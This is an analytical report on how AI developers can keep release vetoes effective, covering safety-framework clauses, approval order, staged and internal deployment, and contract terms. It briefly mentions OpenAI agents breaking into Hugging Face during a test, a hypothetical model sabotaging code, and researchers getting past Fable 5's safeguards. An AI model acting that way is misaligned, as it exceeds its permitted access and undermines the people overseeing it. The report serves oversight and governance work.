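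In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could stop applying to Meta's model if a rival's model had the same ability.

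Anthropic's May 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. GovAI notes that the February 2026 revision went further by turning some commitments into recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision besides its inconclusive tests. It said that the US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest level of security against theft by foreign states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those protections loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if careful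 developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its earlier promises, but argues that breaking them makes later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which included delaying a model if the safeguards weren't ready. He thought it would have been odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". The same explanation had warned, though, that irresponsible developers might rush ahead while responsible ones kept their word, so the problem was at least visible when people relied on the promise.

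Stelling and colleagues warn more generally that if every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards lowers everybody's. Google DeepMind and OpenAI can each point to the other and correctly say that their own release adds little risk. This argument is sound for a single company facing a reckless rival that will not withdraw its model. It gets weaker as more companies use it, because each is then part of the reason the others relax their standards.

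Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also publish the comparison and explain how it affected the decision. Using the comparison to loosen the rule therefore gives more people the power to refuse. This is only a partial remedy, because the chief executive and the officer presumably judge whether the comparison played a "major role".

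The policy also retains a promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was under control. But companies rarely have clear evidence about their rivals' unreleased models. And the delay is easier to end than to start, because it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but the same people would make that decision.

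### The night before Challenger

People with the formal authority to stop a launch can give up that authority under pressure without breaking a rule. On 27 January 1986, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of its coldest flight so far.

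At first, the objection from Thiokol's engineers was enough to stop the Challenger launch. A NASA manager said that the contractor's advice appalled him but that he would not launch against it, and a colleague asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes off the line and took about half an hour. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch, without giving the engineers who had objected a vote, and one of them signed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

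The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself on the Challenger launch, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". NASA had only questioned Thiokol's objection, not overruled it, but Thiokol depended on NASA's business and withdrew it. Thiokol had let its managers, rather than the engineers who understood the booster joint, decide whether to object.

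The engineers were used to showing that a rocket was safe to fly, but that night they also felt they had to prove it would fail. They couldn't, because they had little data from cold launches. A safety team with ambiguous results about a new model would be in the same position if the chief executive asked it to prove that the model was dangerous. The NASA officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the argument, so they had no chance to side with the engineers.

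Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers pressured Thiokol, their contractor, to withdraw its objection. The comparison with AI is limited because none of the published accounts describes a customer taking part in a developer's release decision, but a chief executive can easily put the same pressure on a risk officer. A company could guard against this by allowing only the person who made an objection to withdraw it, in writing and with the new evidence attached, and by sending every objection to the board, including those later withdrawn.

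Directors can also lose their authority in practice, as OpenAI's did when they dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days. They had no duty to increase profits, but TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that the employees who joined Microsoft in pressing for his return owned valuable equity. The directors kept their legal power throughout but couldn't use it against people the company needed to survive.

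### Signs of a weak veto

A veto that nobody has used is hard to judge. Staff may never submit a bad model because they are sure the reviewers would refuse it, or they may not worry about a refusal because they are sure the reviewers would give in. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and people inside the company may not be able to either. Refusing a minor release is some evidence that the veto works, though much weaker evidence than overruling the chief executive on a flagship model that customers are waiting for.

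A company can test a veto without waiting for a dangerous model. NVIDIA promises in its framework to run regular safety drills for its emergency plans, and a developer could run a similar drill for a refusal. A reviewer would refuse a planned release, with only a few people aware that it was an exercise. Within about a day, the company would know whether the engineers had stopped the rollout, whether the sales team had something to tell customers, and whether anyone had asked the reviewer to reverse the decision.

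Frequent exceptions are another bad sign. From July 1985, NASA had a formal constraint against launching until it had dealt with the O-ring problem, but a manager followed the procedure for waiving it on six flights in a row. An AI developer's equivalent might be a test it marks as incomplete for every release, or a threshold it redefines whenever a model gets close. Somebody should count the waivers and send the number to the board.

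The reviewer's resources also matter. A committee of four part-time directors without staff can read a summary, but it can't rerun a test that looks wrong. If its members can't postpone the meeting, a manager can prevent a proper review by delivering 300 pages the night before. Reviewers who don't know what the company has promised its customers won't understand why their colleagues are rushing the release.

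## Putting the approvals in the right order

It is much harder for a reviewer to refuse a release once the company has announced a launch date. A company can protect the reviewer's power to refuse by arranging its approvals so that promises to customers come last.

Ziosi and colleagues set out the order that general risk-management standards use. An organisation first decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the risks, analyses them, compares the results with the criteria it set at the start, and reduces any risk that is too high. The table applies that order to an AI release.

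| Step | Why it comes at this point | Much harder to refuse afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the pass criteria | Nobody knows yet which ones the model will fail | No |
| 2. Fix the final version | Test results may not hold for a different version | No |
| 3. Test | The results show which safeguards the model needs | No |
| 4. Add safeguards | Engineers can aim them at the dangers the tests found | No |
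| 5. Retest | Safeguards can fail, or change how the model behaves | No |
| 6. Review | Reviewers need the complete evidence | No |
| 7. Decide | The people deciding need the reviewers' reasoning | Slightly, because someone must reverse a recorded decision |
| 8. Announce a date or promise delivery | The company now knows what it can deliver | Yes |
| 9. Give a first group access | Any problem affects fewer people | Yes |
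| 10. Give everyone access | The company has seen how the first group used the model | Yes, because it can then only withdraw the model |

A useful criterion specifies the test, the result that counts as a failure, and what happens if the model fails. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with medical trials, where researchers register in advance what will count as success so that they can't change the standard to fit the result. No set of criteria can cover everything, so reviewers should also be free to refuse a model that passes them all. Approving a model that fails any criterion should require a written waiver.

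Keeping the version fixed is hard because some safeguards change the model. Adding a separate classifier leaves the model unchanged, but training the model further to refuse dangerous requests creates a new version. The testers then need to repeat the original tests as well as attack the new safeguards. Recording a digital fingerprint of the model file at each test would let anyone confirm later that the company released the version that was tested.

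Some of the work can overlap. Staff can write the criteria while the model is still training, and engineers can build classifiers using an earlier version. But the final retest has to wait until the safeguards are finished, and the decision has to wait for the review.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones can make the release inevitable. They want the record to cover those earlier decisions too, including which tests the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

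Announcing last costs the developer sales. If the sales team needs three weeks of public notice after the decision, a model that would earn an extra $500 million a week loses $1.5 billion in sales. But developers don't have to ship models to shops, so they can announce a model on the day they open access and lose much less. They can also keep an internal target date. That date will put some pressure on staff too, but the company can move it without having to explain the change to customers.

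### A launch announced for week 12

Suppose a developer announces a launch for the end of week 12. Testing takes four weeks, safeguards and retesting take three, and review takes one. That makes eight weeks of work, so the final model must be ready by the end of week 4. The table compares this plan with one in which the model is not ready until the end of week 9.

| Work | Time needed | Arrives in week 4 | Arrives in week 9, date kept | Arrives in week 9, date moved |
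|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 4 weeks | Weeks 5–8 | 1.5 weeks | Weeks 10–13 |
| Safeguards and retesting | 3 weeks | Weeks 9–11 | About 8 days | Weeks 14–16 |
| Review | 1 week | Week 12 | Under 3 days | Week 17 |
| Launch | | End of week 12 | End of week 12 | End of week 17 |

The fourth column cuts every task by the same proportion, which probably overstates the time left for review. Testing comes first and tends to take as long as it needs. If testing takes two of the three remaining weeks and the safeguards take the third, the reviewers get the results on launch day.

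The testers would also have to drop some tests. They can run automated tests overnight, so they would cut the slow ones, such as studies with human participants or long attempts to break the safeguards. Even a good test loses much of its value this late. If a tester finds a serious problem in week 11 and the fix takes three weeks, the company can't make the fix without missing its release date.

Moving the launch to week 17 would cost $2.5 billion in lost sales, at $500 million a week, if the computers sat idle. Agreeing to that in week 9, with customers already waiting, would be harder than agreeing in week 1 that the launch moves back a week for every week the model is late. The company could also keep an older, tested version ready to launch instead, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-4o.

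Even if the model arrives on time, the original plan leaves no time for a failed retest. If the safeguards don't hold up in retesting, the engineers need another three weeks and the launch slips to week 15. By announcing week 12, the company has in effect predicted that the safeguards will work the first time. To leave room for one failed attempt, it would need the final version by the end of week 1.

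### What happened when drug reviewers had deadlines

The best-known evidence on safety reviews and deadlines comes from medicine. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to decide on new drugs faster in return for fees from drug companies. The average review shortened from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

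In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn published a study comparing the safety of drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with that of drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved close to a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

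The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published new figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA's records were missing many more.

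The revised percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying four or five warnings could noticeably change the result.

In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published another study linking deadlines to safety problems. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written a letter about the 2008 study, replied with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They objected that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and allowed for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

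An alternative explanation is that reviewers probably take longer over doubtful drugs, which are also more likely to cause trouble later, whether or not there is a deadline. The FDA had an interest in defending its reviews, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. The drug studies make it plausible that deadlines harm safety reviews, but they don't establish it, and their percentages can't be applied to AI.

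A launch date may put more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's decision deadline did, because an AI developer can meet a promised launch date only by approving the model, while the FDA could meet its deadline by rejecting a drug. The FDA also doesn't profit from sales of the drugs it approves, although drug company fees paid for about half of its review budget in 2008.

AI developers have some advantages over the FDA. They can set and change their own dates, and they can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, whereas a drug can't be changed once a patient has taken it. A developer that wants a deadline could copy the FDA by promising customers a release decision by week 12, rather than a model. Customers would know when to expect the decision, and reviewers could reject the release without making the company break a promise.

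### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the people signing off a middle option between refusing a model and releasing it to everyone. Anthropic has staged its releases since its first Claude model, which only approved users could try. It opened Claude 2 to the public in July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

The first stage limits how many people can misuse the model and brings in some money. Suppose the first customers bring in a fifth of the extra $500 million a week. Delaying wider release by six weeks would then cost $2.4 billion instead of $3.0 billion, assuming the spare computers would otherwise have sat idle.

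Waiting can still shrink a developer's lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected organisations were using the model for roughly the second half of that time. The dates come from Amodei, and Anthropic had published no launch date to check them against.

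The first stage also produces evidence, though that evidence depends on who takes part. If 200 security companies use a model for two months without trouble, that is encouraging evidence of how the model behaves in real work. It is little evidence of what criminals would do with the model, because the AI company chose customers who weren't criminals.

Those 200 companies also create pressure to approve the second stage. They build products on the model, and their competitors ask the sales team when they can have it. By the time the reviewers consider wider release, the waiting list may be worth more than the original contracts. If the reviewers refuse, the AI company has to either leave 200 customers with an advantage nobody else can buy or take the model away from them.

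A developer can reduce this pressure by treating each stage as a separate release with its own sign-off. It should write the criteria for the second stage before the first begins and tell the first customers that wider access may never come. If the sales team has already quoted a date for general access, the second sign-off has the same problem as the launch in week 12.

### Use inside the company

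A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Holding back a public release also doesn't slow capability growth inside the company, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, because the researchers can keep working with the new model.

Companies therefore need a sign-off for internal deployment as well. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its Responsible Scaling Policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei has since proposed a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

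An internal sign-off could follow a shorter version of the same sequence. A small test team would use the model first, in a closed environment, then safety researchers. Other employees would get it only after someone had compared the results with criteria written in advance. The hardest permission to reverse is letting the model write code for the company's own systems or help build its successor. If testers later discovered that the model sometimes sabotages code, the company would have to check everything it had written.

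Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but staff may use it for safety and security research if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic wants to give human researchers time to examine each new model before it helps to build the next.

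*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits of this kind among five principles for legislation. Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Mynavi News reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

Fourteen days isn't long enough for a full review. In the 12-week example, it would cover half the testing and none of the safeguards. The 14-day period also ends on a fixed day, even if the tests are unfinished or have found a problem. A minimum wait that ends only when the model has met written criteria would be better for a sign-off.

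Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. The distinction can be difficult to draw, because a researcher who uses the new model to make an older one follow instructions more reliably may be making the older model both safer and more useful. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check a sample of such cases.

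Other critics think the wait is too short to slow AI development much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

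Those estimates measure the pace of the whole field. A two-week wait could barely slow the field and still be useful if testers found a serious flaw on day ten. A company that can do nearly as well with its previous model gives up little by waiting, so it could probably wait longer.

### Publishing how long building and checking took

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for every new frontier model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it agreed to beforehand. That review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

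Rosenbacke and colleagues are looking for "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before dealing with important questions about the last one. They don't think checking must take less time than building, or that any particular ratio is safe. Suppose one model takes 30 weeks to build and eight to check, and its successor takes 20 and eight. The shorter build isn't a problem if the reviewers finished their work on the first model. If four serious findings were still open when training of the second began, the company has review debt, but you couldn't tell that from the build and review times alone. The researchers therefore also want each developer to publish a rule in advance stating what it must finish before taking the next step.

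Checking can take a long time. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from OpenAI's agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The delay of about two months is as long as the testing, safeguards and review combined in the 12-week example.

A developer could manipulate both the building time and the checking time. It could understate the building time by leaving out early training runs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want that time recorded in stages from the first run. It could shorten the checking time by narrowing the questions or by declaring the review complete before the team understands the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to record both times, hold the raw logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change in the counting rules. Until there is one, the developer would record the times itself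 and publish its definitions alongside the numbers.

A developer could also lengthen the time to check to look careful, for example by making reviewers wait two weeks for computer access. Neither a high nor a low number is clearly good, so the figures are hard to interpret without the list of open questions and disagreements that Rosenbacke and colleagues want published with them. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea. The idea is easy to try, though, and a single developer could start without waiting for its rivals.

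### Signs that the order has slipped

A reviewer can often spot a problem with the sequence by comparing the dates on a few documents:

- Testers used an earlier version of the model, and nobody repeated the tests on the final one.
- Someone changed the pass criteria after seeing the results.
- The company announced the launch before the final version existed.
- Engineers changed the safeguards after the last retest.
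- The slowest tests are missing from the report, or marked as continuing after release.
- Most employees had access to the model before anyone signed off on internal use.
- First-stage customers have a date for general access.
- Reviews always finish just before the launch, however complicated the model is.

A release may fail a test because the test is broken. For example, the test may count polite refusals as dangerous answers. The criterion should then change, but the testers should keep the original result, explain the fault in writing, and run the corrected test again. Someone who doesn't answer to the head of product should approve the change. If every correction over a year turns a fail into a pass, the process for correcting tests is probably also at fault.

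## Writing contracts that leave the release decision open

A developer can put its approvals in a sensible order and still be bound by a year-old contract to deliver a named model in March. Lawyers can avoid this when drafting the contract, but somebody has to pay for the flexibility.

### Terms for customers

The most direct protection is to make delivery depend on sign-off. This is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if a stated event happens. If the reviewers refuse the model, the developer hasn't broken its promise, because its duty to deliver never began. The customer bears the cost. It may have planned a product around the model, so it will probably want a lower price or a way out. A clause could read:

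> The Developer will supply the New Model only after its Release Reviewers have approved it in writing under the published Safety Framework. The Developer does not promise that they will approve it, or when. If they have not approved it by [date], the Customer may cancel its order and recover everything it has paid for the New Model. The Developer may not supply the New Model to any comparable customer before it supplies the Customer.

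The last sentence makes it harder for a developer to invent a safety problem so it can sell the model to someone else for more.

This clause removes the penalty for refusing a release, but a developer that expects $200 million on delivery still gets nothing if its reviewers say no. The clause can also fail because of a promise made elsewhere. If the finance department has borrowed against the order and told the lender that the money will arrive by June, the developer is again under pressure to release by a fixed date.

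A simpler contract names no model and no date. The disadvantage again falls on the customer, which can't be sure what it will get. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, covers "the Services" in general, and Anthropic supplies them "as available". Large customers may have negotiated different terms.

Even if the main text of a contract names no model or release date, other documents can easily introduce one. A salesperson may send a product plan with "first quarter" written next to the new model. Or the technical schedule may require a coding test score that only the unreleased model can reach, which amounts to naming the model. Whoever checks the contract should read the schedules and the sales correspondence as well as the main text.

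### The June 2026 interruption

A developer may also have to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend any part of its service if the service is at risk or under attack, if the law prohibits supplying it, if the cost rises materially, or if one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts it off. Anthropic owes customers nothing for the losses that follow.

The clause mattered within days of Fable 5's release. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone,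 as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

According to Terms.Law, which publishes commentary by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov, customers were without access for 19 days. That matches the dates for people who used Fable 5 directly through Anthropic. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore those services "as quickly as possible".

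The standard terms allowed Anthropic to do this. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, had recorded the suspension clause in May, before Anthropic used it. Anthropic had to make reasonable efforts to notify customers and to restore access as soon as it reasonably could. Customers could leave at any time but had no claim for lost business. Those who paid by use owed nothing for requests they couldn't make. It isn't public whether customers who had promised a minimum spend got any relief.

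Tokmakov thinks ordinary software contracts deal badly with a legal order to suspend a service. The customer cites an uptime promise, and the supplier replies that a suspension required by law isn't an outage. As a compromise, he proposes that the supplier pay no compensation, but that the customer stop paying after a stated number of days and be allowed to end the contract after a longer period.

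The standard terms are less clear about a withdrawal that the developer chooses. If Anthropic's own testers had found the weakness and wanted Fable 5 offline that afternoon, none of the listed grounds would plainly have covered it, unless a dangerous model counts as a risk to the service. Anthropic can end the whole agreement for any reason, but only on 30 days' notice. OpenAI has a broader term, quoted by ConductAtlas, that lets it suspend access when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that this is necessary to prevent harm.

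A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model quickly should list its own safety findings as a ground for suspension in its customer contracts. Customers would bear the cost of a suspension, and they would have reason to worry that the developer could cite safety to push them from an old, cheap model to a new, expensive one. Requiring a written finding from the safety team would make this harder.

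### Supplying an earlier model

A contract can give the developer the right to supply an older model when a new one is late, so that the customer still gets something useful and the developer keeps some of the revenue. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models but could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Since Fable 5 came back, Opus 4.8 has also answered the requests that a new classifier blocks.

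Tokmakov advises customers to define the service by what it does, such as summarising documents, and to let the supplier substitute a comparable model. He says businesses with this freedom kept operating in June. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the order mattered most to companies whose software automatically moves to the latest model. A developer could therefore ask its customers to keep their software compatible with the previous model.

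The customer bears part of the loss because it gets a weaker product, though a lower price for the earlier model would share that loss with the developer. Tokmakov also wants the contract to set a minimum quality, so that a supplier can't substitute a model two generations old. If the parties set that minimum at the level they expect the new model to reach, no earlier model will qualify, and the developer has in effect promised the new one. They can avoid this by setting it at the level of a model already on sale when they sign.

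The right is useless if the developer has retired the old model to free up computers, or if the old model has the same flaw.

### Why a chosen delay is unlikely to be force majeure

A developer without any of these terms could try to invoke force majeure, the clause that excuses a party from its obligations after events outside its control, such as wars or floods. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* explains that New York courts read these clauses narrowly and generally excuse a party only if the clause specifically includes the event that kept it from performing. Delaware courts have been more willing to enforce broad wording. The party that wants to be excused has to prove its case, and financial hardship usually isn't enough.

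A developer that refuses to release its own model has three problems: the decision was within its control, it could have supplied the model, which was already finished, and a failed test is a foreseeable result of testing.

The nearest precedent in Quinn Emanuel's guide is a 2001 New York case, Macalloy v. Metallurg. Macalloy had closed its plant because environmental rules had become costly to follow, and the court held that a voluntary shutdown was not force majeure. A developer that refused to release a dangerous model would have a more admirable reason, but it would face the same legal difficulty because it could have performed the contract and chose not to.

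The government's order in June is much more likely to qualify as an excuse, provided that the clause lists government action. This could give a developer that finds a dangerous flaw a perverse incentive to wait for a government order, which may excuse it, because withdrawing the model on its own may break the contract. An express right to withdraw a model on safety grounds removes that incentive.

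Invoking the clause wrongly is also risky. Quinn Emanuel warns that a court may treat an unfounded notice as the sender's refusal to perform, which may let the other party end the contract.

Even a valid excuse for delivering late might not reduce the developer's own bills. In a 2022 Delaware case, the cinema company Regal still owed rent for premises in a shopping mall that the government had shut during the pandemic. A developer with a take-or-pay contract could be in the same position unless the clause expressly covers minimum payments.

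### Cancelling a computing contract on notice

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are the main example of a large computing contract that the buyer can leave. Under the terms in SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, quoted by Willison, the agreements "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice." According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic's own filing adds that neither party can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The companies amended the agreements between May and October, which may explain the difference. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the earliest exits would be in late April and late June 2027.

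The right to cancel on 90 days' notice is nearly useless for a short delay, because a six-week delay would be over before the payments stopped. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, so it would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period and then lose computers it needed for the launch. Cancellation suits a developer that expects to need less computing for a year or more.

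Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said his company asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. A supplier that can leave in 90 days can also demand a higher price to stay. If it does so during a safety delay, the developer may badly need the revenue from a launch.

A right to take less capacity would be a gentler alternative. Under a separate agreement with SpaceX, Google may cancel, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX misses a delivery date, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. A developer could ask for a similar reduction when its own model, rather than the supplier's delivery, is late, but the supplier would want to be paid for it.

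### The supposed right to reclaim computers over harm

The day after the companies announced the deal in May, Musk also claimed in a post that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Sensemaker, a critical blog, points out that these words aren't in the leaked text of the deal. The termination wording that Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus doesn't mention harm either.

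The claim is therefore best treated as a public statement by the supplier's chief executive, though the full agreements could contain a similar clause. After the initial periods end, SpaceX won't need one, because it can give 90 days' notice for any reason.

Musk's sentence would make a poor safety condition. It doesn't define harm or name anyone to judge it, so Musk would presumably decide. In February he had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", and by May he was satisfied that Claude was "good for humanity". He also sells a competing chatbot, so a developer that accepted such a clause could lose its computers because of a rival's opinion. The clause also wouldn't help the developer's own reviewers refuse a release. A usable version would specify the kind of incident, name an independent judge and give the developer time to fix the problem.

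### Passing unused capacity to somebody else

A right to resell or reassign computing capacity lets a developer keep its contract and recover some of the money during a delay. It might be the easiest of these terms to obtain, because the supplier's income doesn't change. The clause could be short:

> The Buyer may let another user take any part of the Capacity for up to [26] weeks, on [10] days' notice to the Supplier. The Supplier may object only if the arrangement would break the law or the Supplier's written security rules. The Buyer still owes the full Fee and keeps whatever the other user pays.

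The developer bears the cost if it finds no taker for its computing capacity, or finds one only at a discount. That is most likely when demand for computing is weak everywhere, which may also be when the developer most needs the money.

A cloud company might still refuse to allow subletting, since it wouldn't want Anthropic to undercut it using its own machines. Anthropic similarly bars its customers from reselling its services without approval. Some developers would also need permission from more than one supplier. Anthropic, for example, leases some of its chips separately from the buildings that house them, and permission to sublet the chips would be useless if the building's owner could turn the new user away.

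### Why suppliers charge for flexibility

Suppliers have good reasons to want fixed payments. Data centre builders typically borrow much of the money, and their lenders rely on the customer's payments for repayment. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic, even though Anthropic has almost no right to cancel its Broadcom leases. If lenders want that much protection on a fixed contract, they will want more on a flexible one. Chips also lose value while idle, Quinn Emanuel notes, and a delay under one contract can trigger penalties or defaults under others.

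An example shows what flexibility might cost. Suppose a supplier needs to earn $5.2 billion a year, or $100 million a week, from a group of computers. It lets the developer stop paying for up to six weeks a year, and the computers sit idle during those weeks.

If the supplier expects the developer to stop for two weeks in an average year, it has to collect the same money over 50 weeks, so it would charge $104 million a week, or 4% more. A cautious lender may insist that the supplier can repay its debt even if the developer stops for all six weeks. That would raise the price to about $113 million a week, or 13% more.

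At the higher price, the developer never gains. In a year when it uses all six weeks, it pays $5.2 billion, the same as under the fixed contract. In a year with no delay, it pays about $680 million extra. The developer would do better to pay the fixed price and reassign the capacity when it needs to.

Another option is to move the unused weeks to the end of the contract. Long-term gas contracts often have a similar provision, called make-up gas, under which a buyer can later collect gas it paid for but did not take. During a six-week delay, a developer would keep paying on schedule, and it would receive six extra weeks of computing at the end of the contract. The lender would get its money on time. The chips would be older by the time the developer used those weeks, and the supplier would have to wait six weeks longer to rent them to another customer.

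SpaceX could offer a short contract partly because it can use the machines for Grok. A landlord who borrowed to build for a single tenant cannot do that. The suppliers most willing to offer a developer flexible terms may therefore be its competitors, who also have the most to gain if its model is late.

### Investment that depends on milestones

Investors can also make their funding conditional on events. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic upfront and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more if milestones were met, according to InterCapital. AMD may buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as deployment reaches agreed milestones, Observer reports. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power.

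Amazon's credit line creates little pressure to release a model, because Amazon has to reach the milestone itself. AMD's milestones presumably depend on installing its chips, which could also go ahead without a new model. The conditions on Amazon's $20 billion aren't public. If they include sales targets, a launch could affect whether Amazon provides the money.

A milestone that required the release of a particular model would make the investor's payment depend on the reviewers' approval, much as Boeing's contract with Southwest tied money to the FAA's training decision. The investor could instead pay when the developer completes a safety review, whatever the reviewers decide. The investor would then risk funding a model that never ships. The developer would have an incentive to finish the review quickly, so the parties would need to agree beforehand which tests the review must include.

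### How governments bought vaccines before approval

In 2020 governments ordered Covid-19 vaccines that no regulator had yet approved. The US agreed in July to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after the FDA had authorised the vaccine and the government had received the doses. The companies made vaccine before the FDA decided, and would have borne the cost if it had refused.

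Two months earlier, the US had promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion towards developing and making at least 300 million doses. This money went into production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The FDA never authorised it, and the government sent some of the doses abroad. The European Union took a middle course, paying part of the manufacturers' early costs as a down payment on later doses.

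The table compares these agreements with two ways of selling an AI model before its review.

| Agreement | When the buyer pays | Who loses money after a refusal | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with Pfizer and BioNTech | On delivery, after authorisation | The companies | The FDA |
| US with AstraZeneca | During development and production | Mostly the US government | The FDA |
| EU advance purchases | Partly upfront, the rest later | Both | The EU, advised by its medicines regulator |
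| AI model, payment on delivery | After sign-off | The developer | The developer |
| AI model, non-refundable deposit | Partly upfront, the rest after sign-off | Both | The developer |

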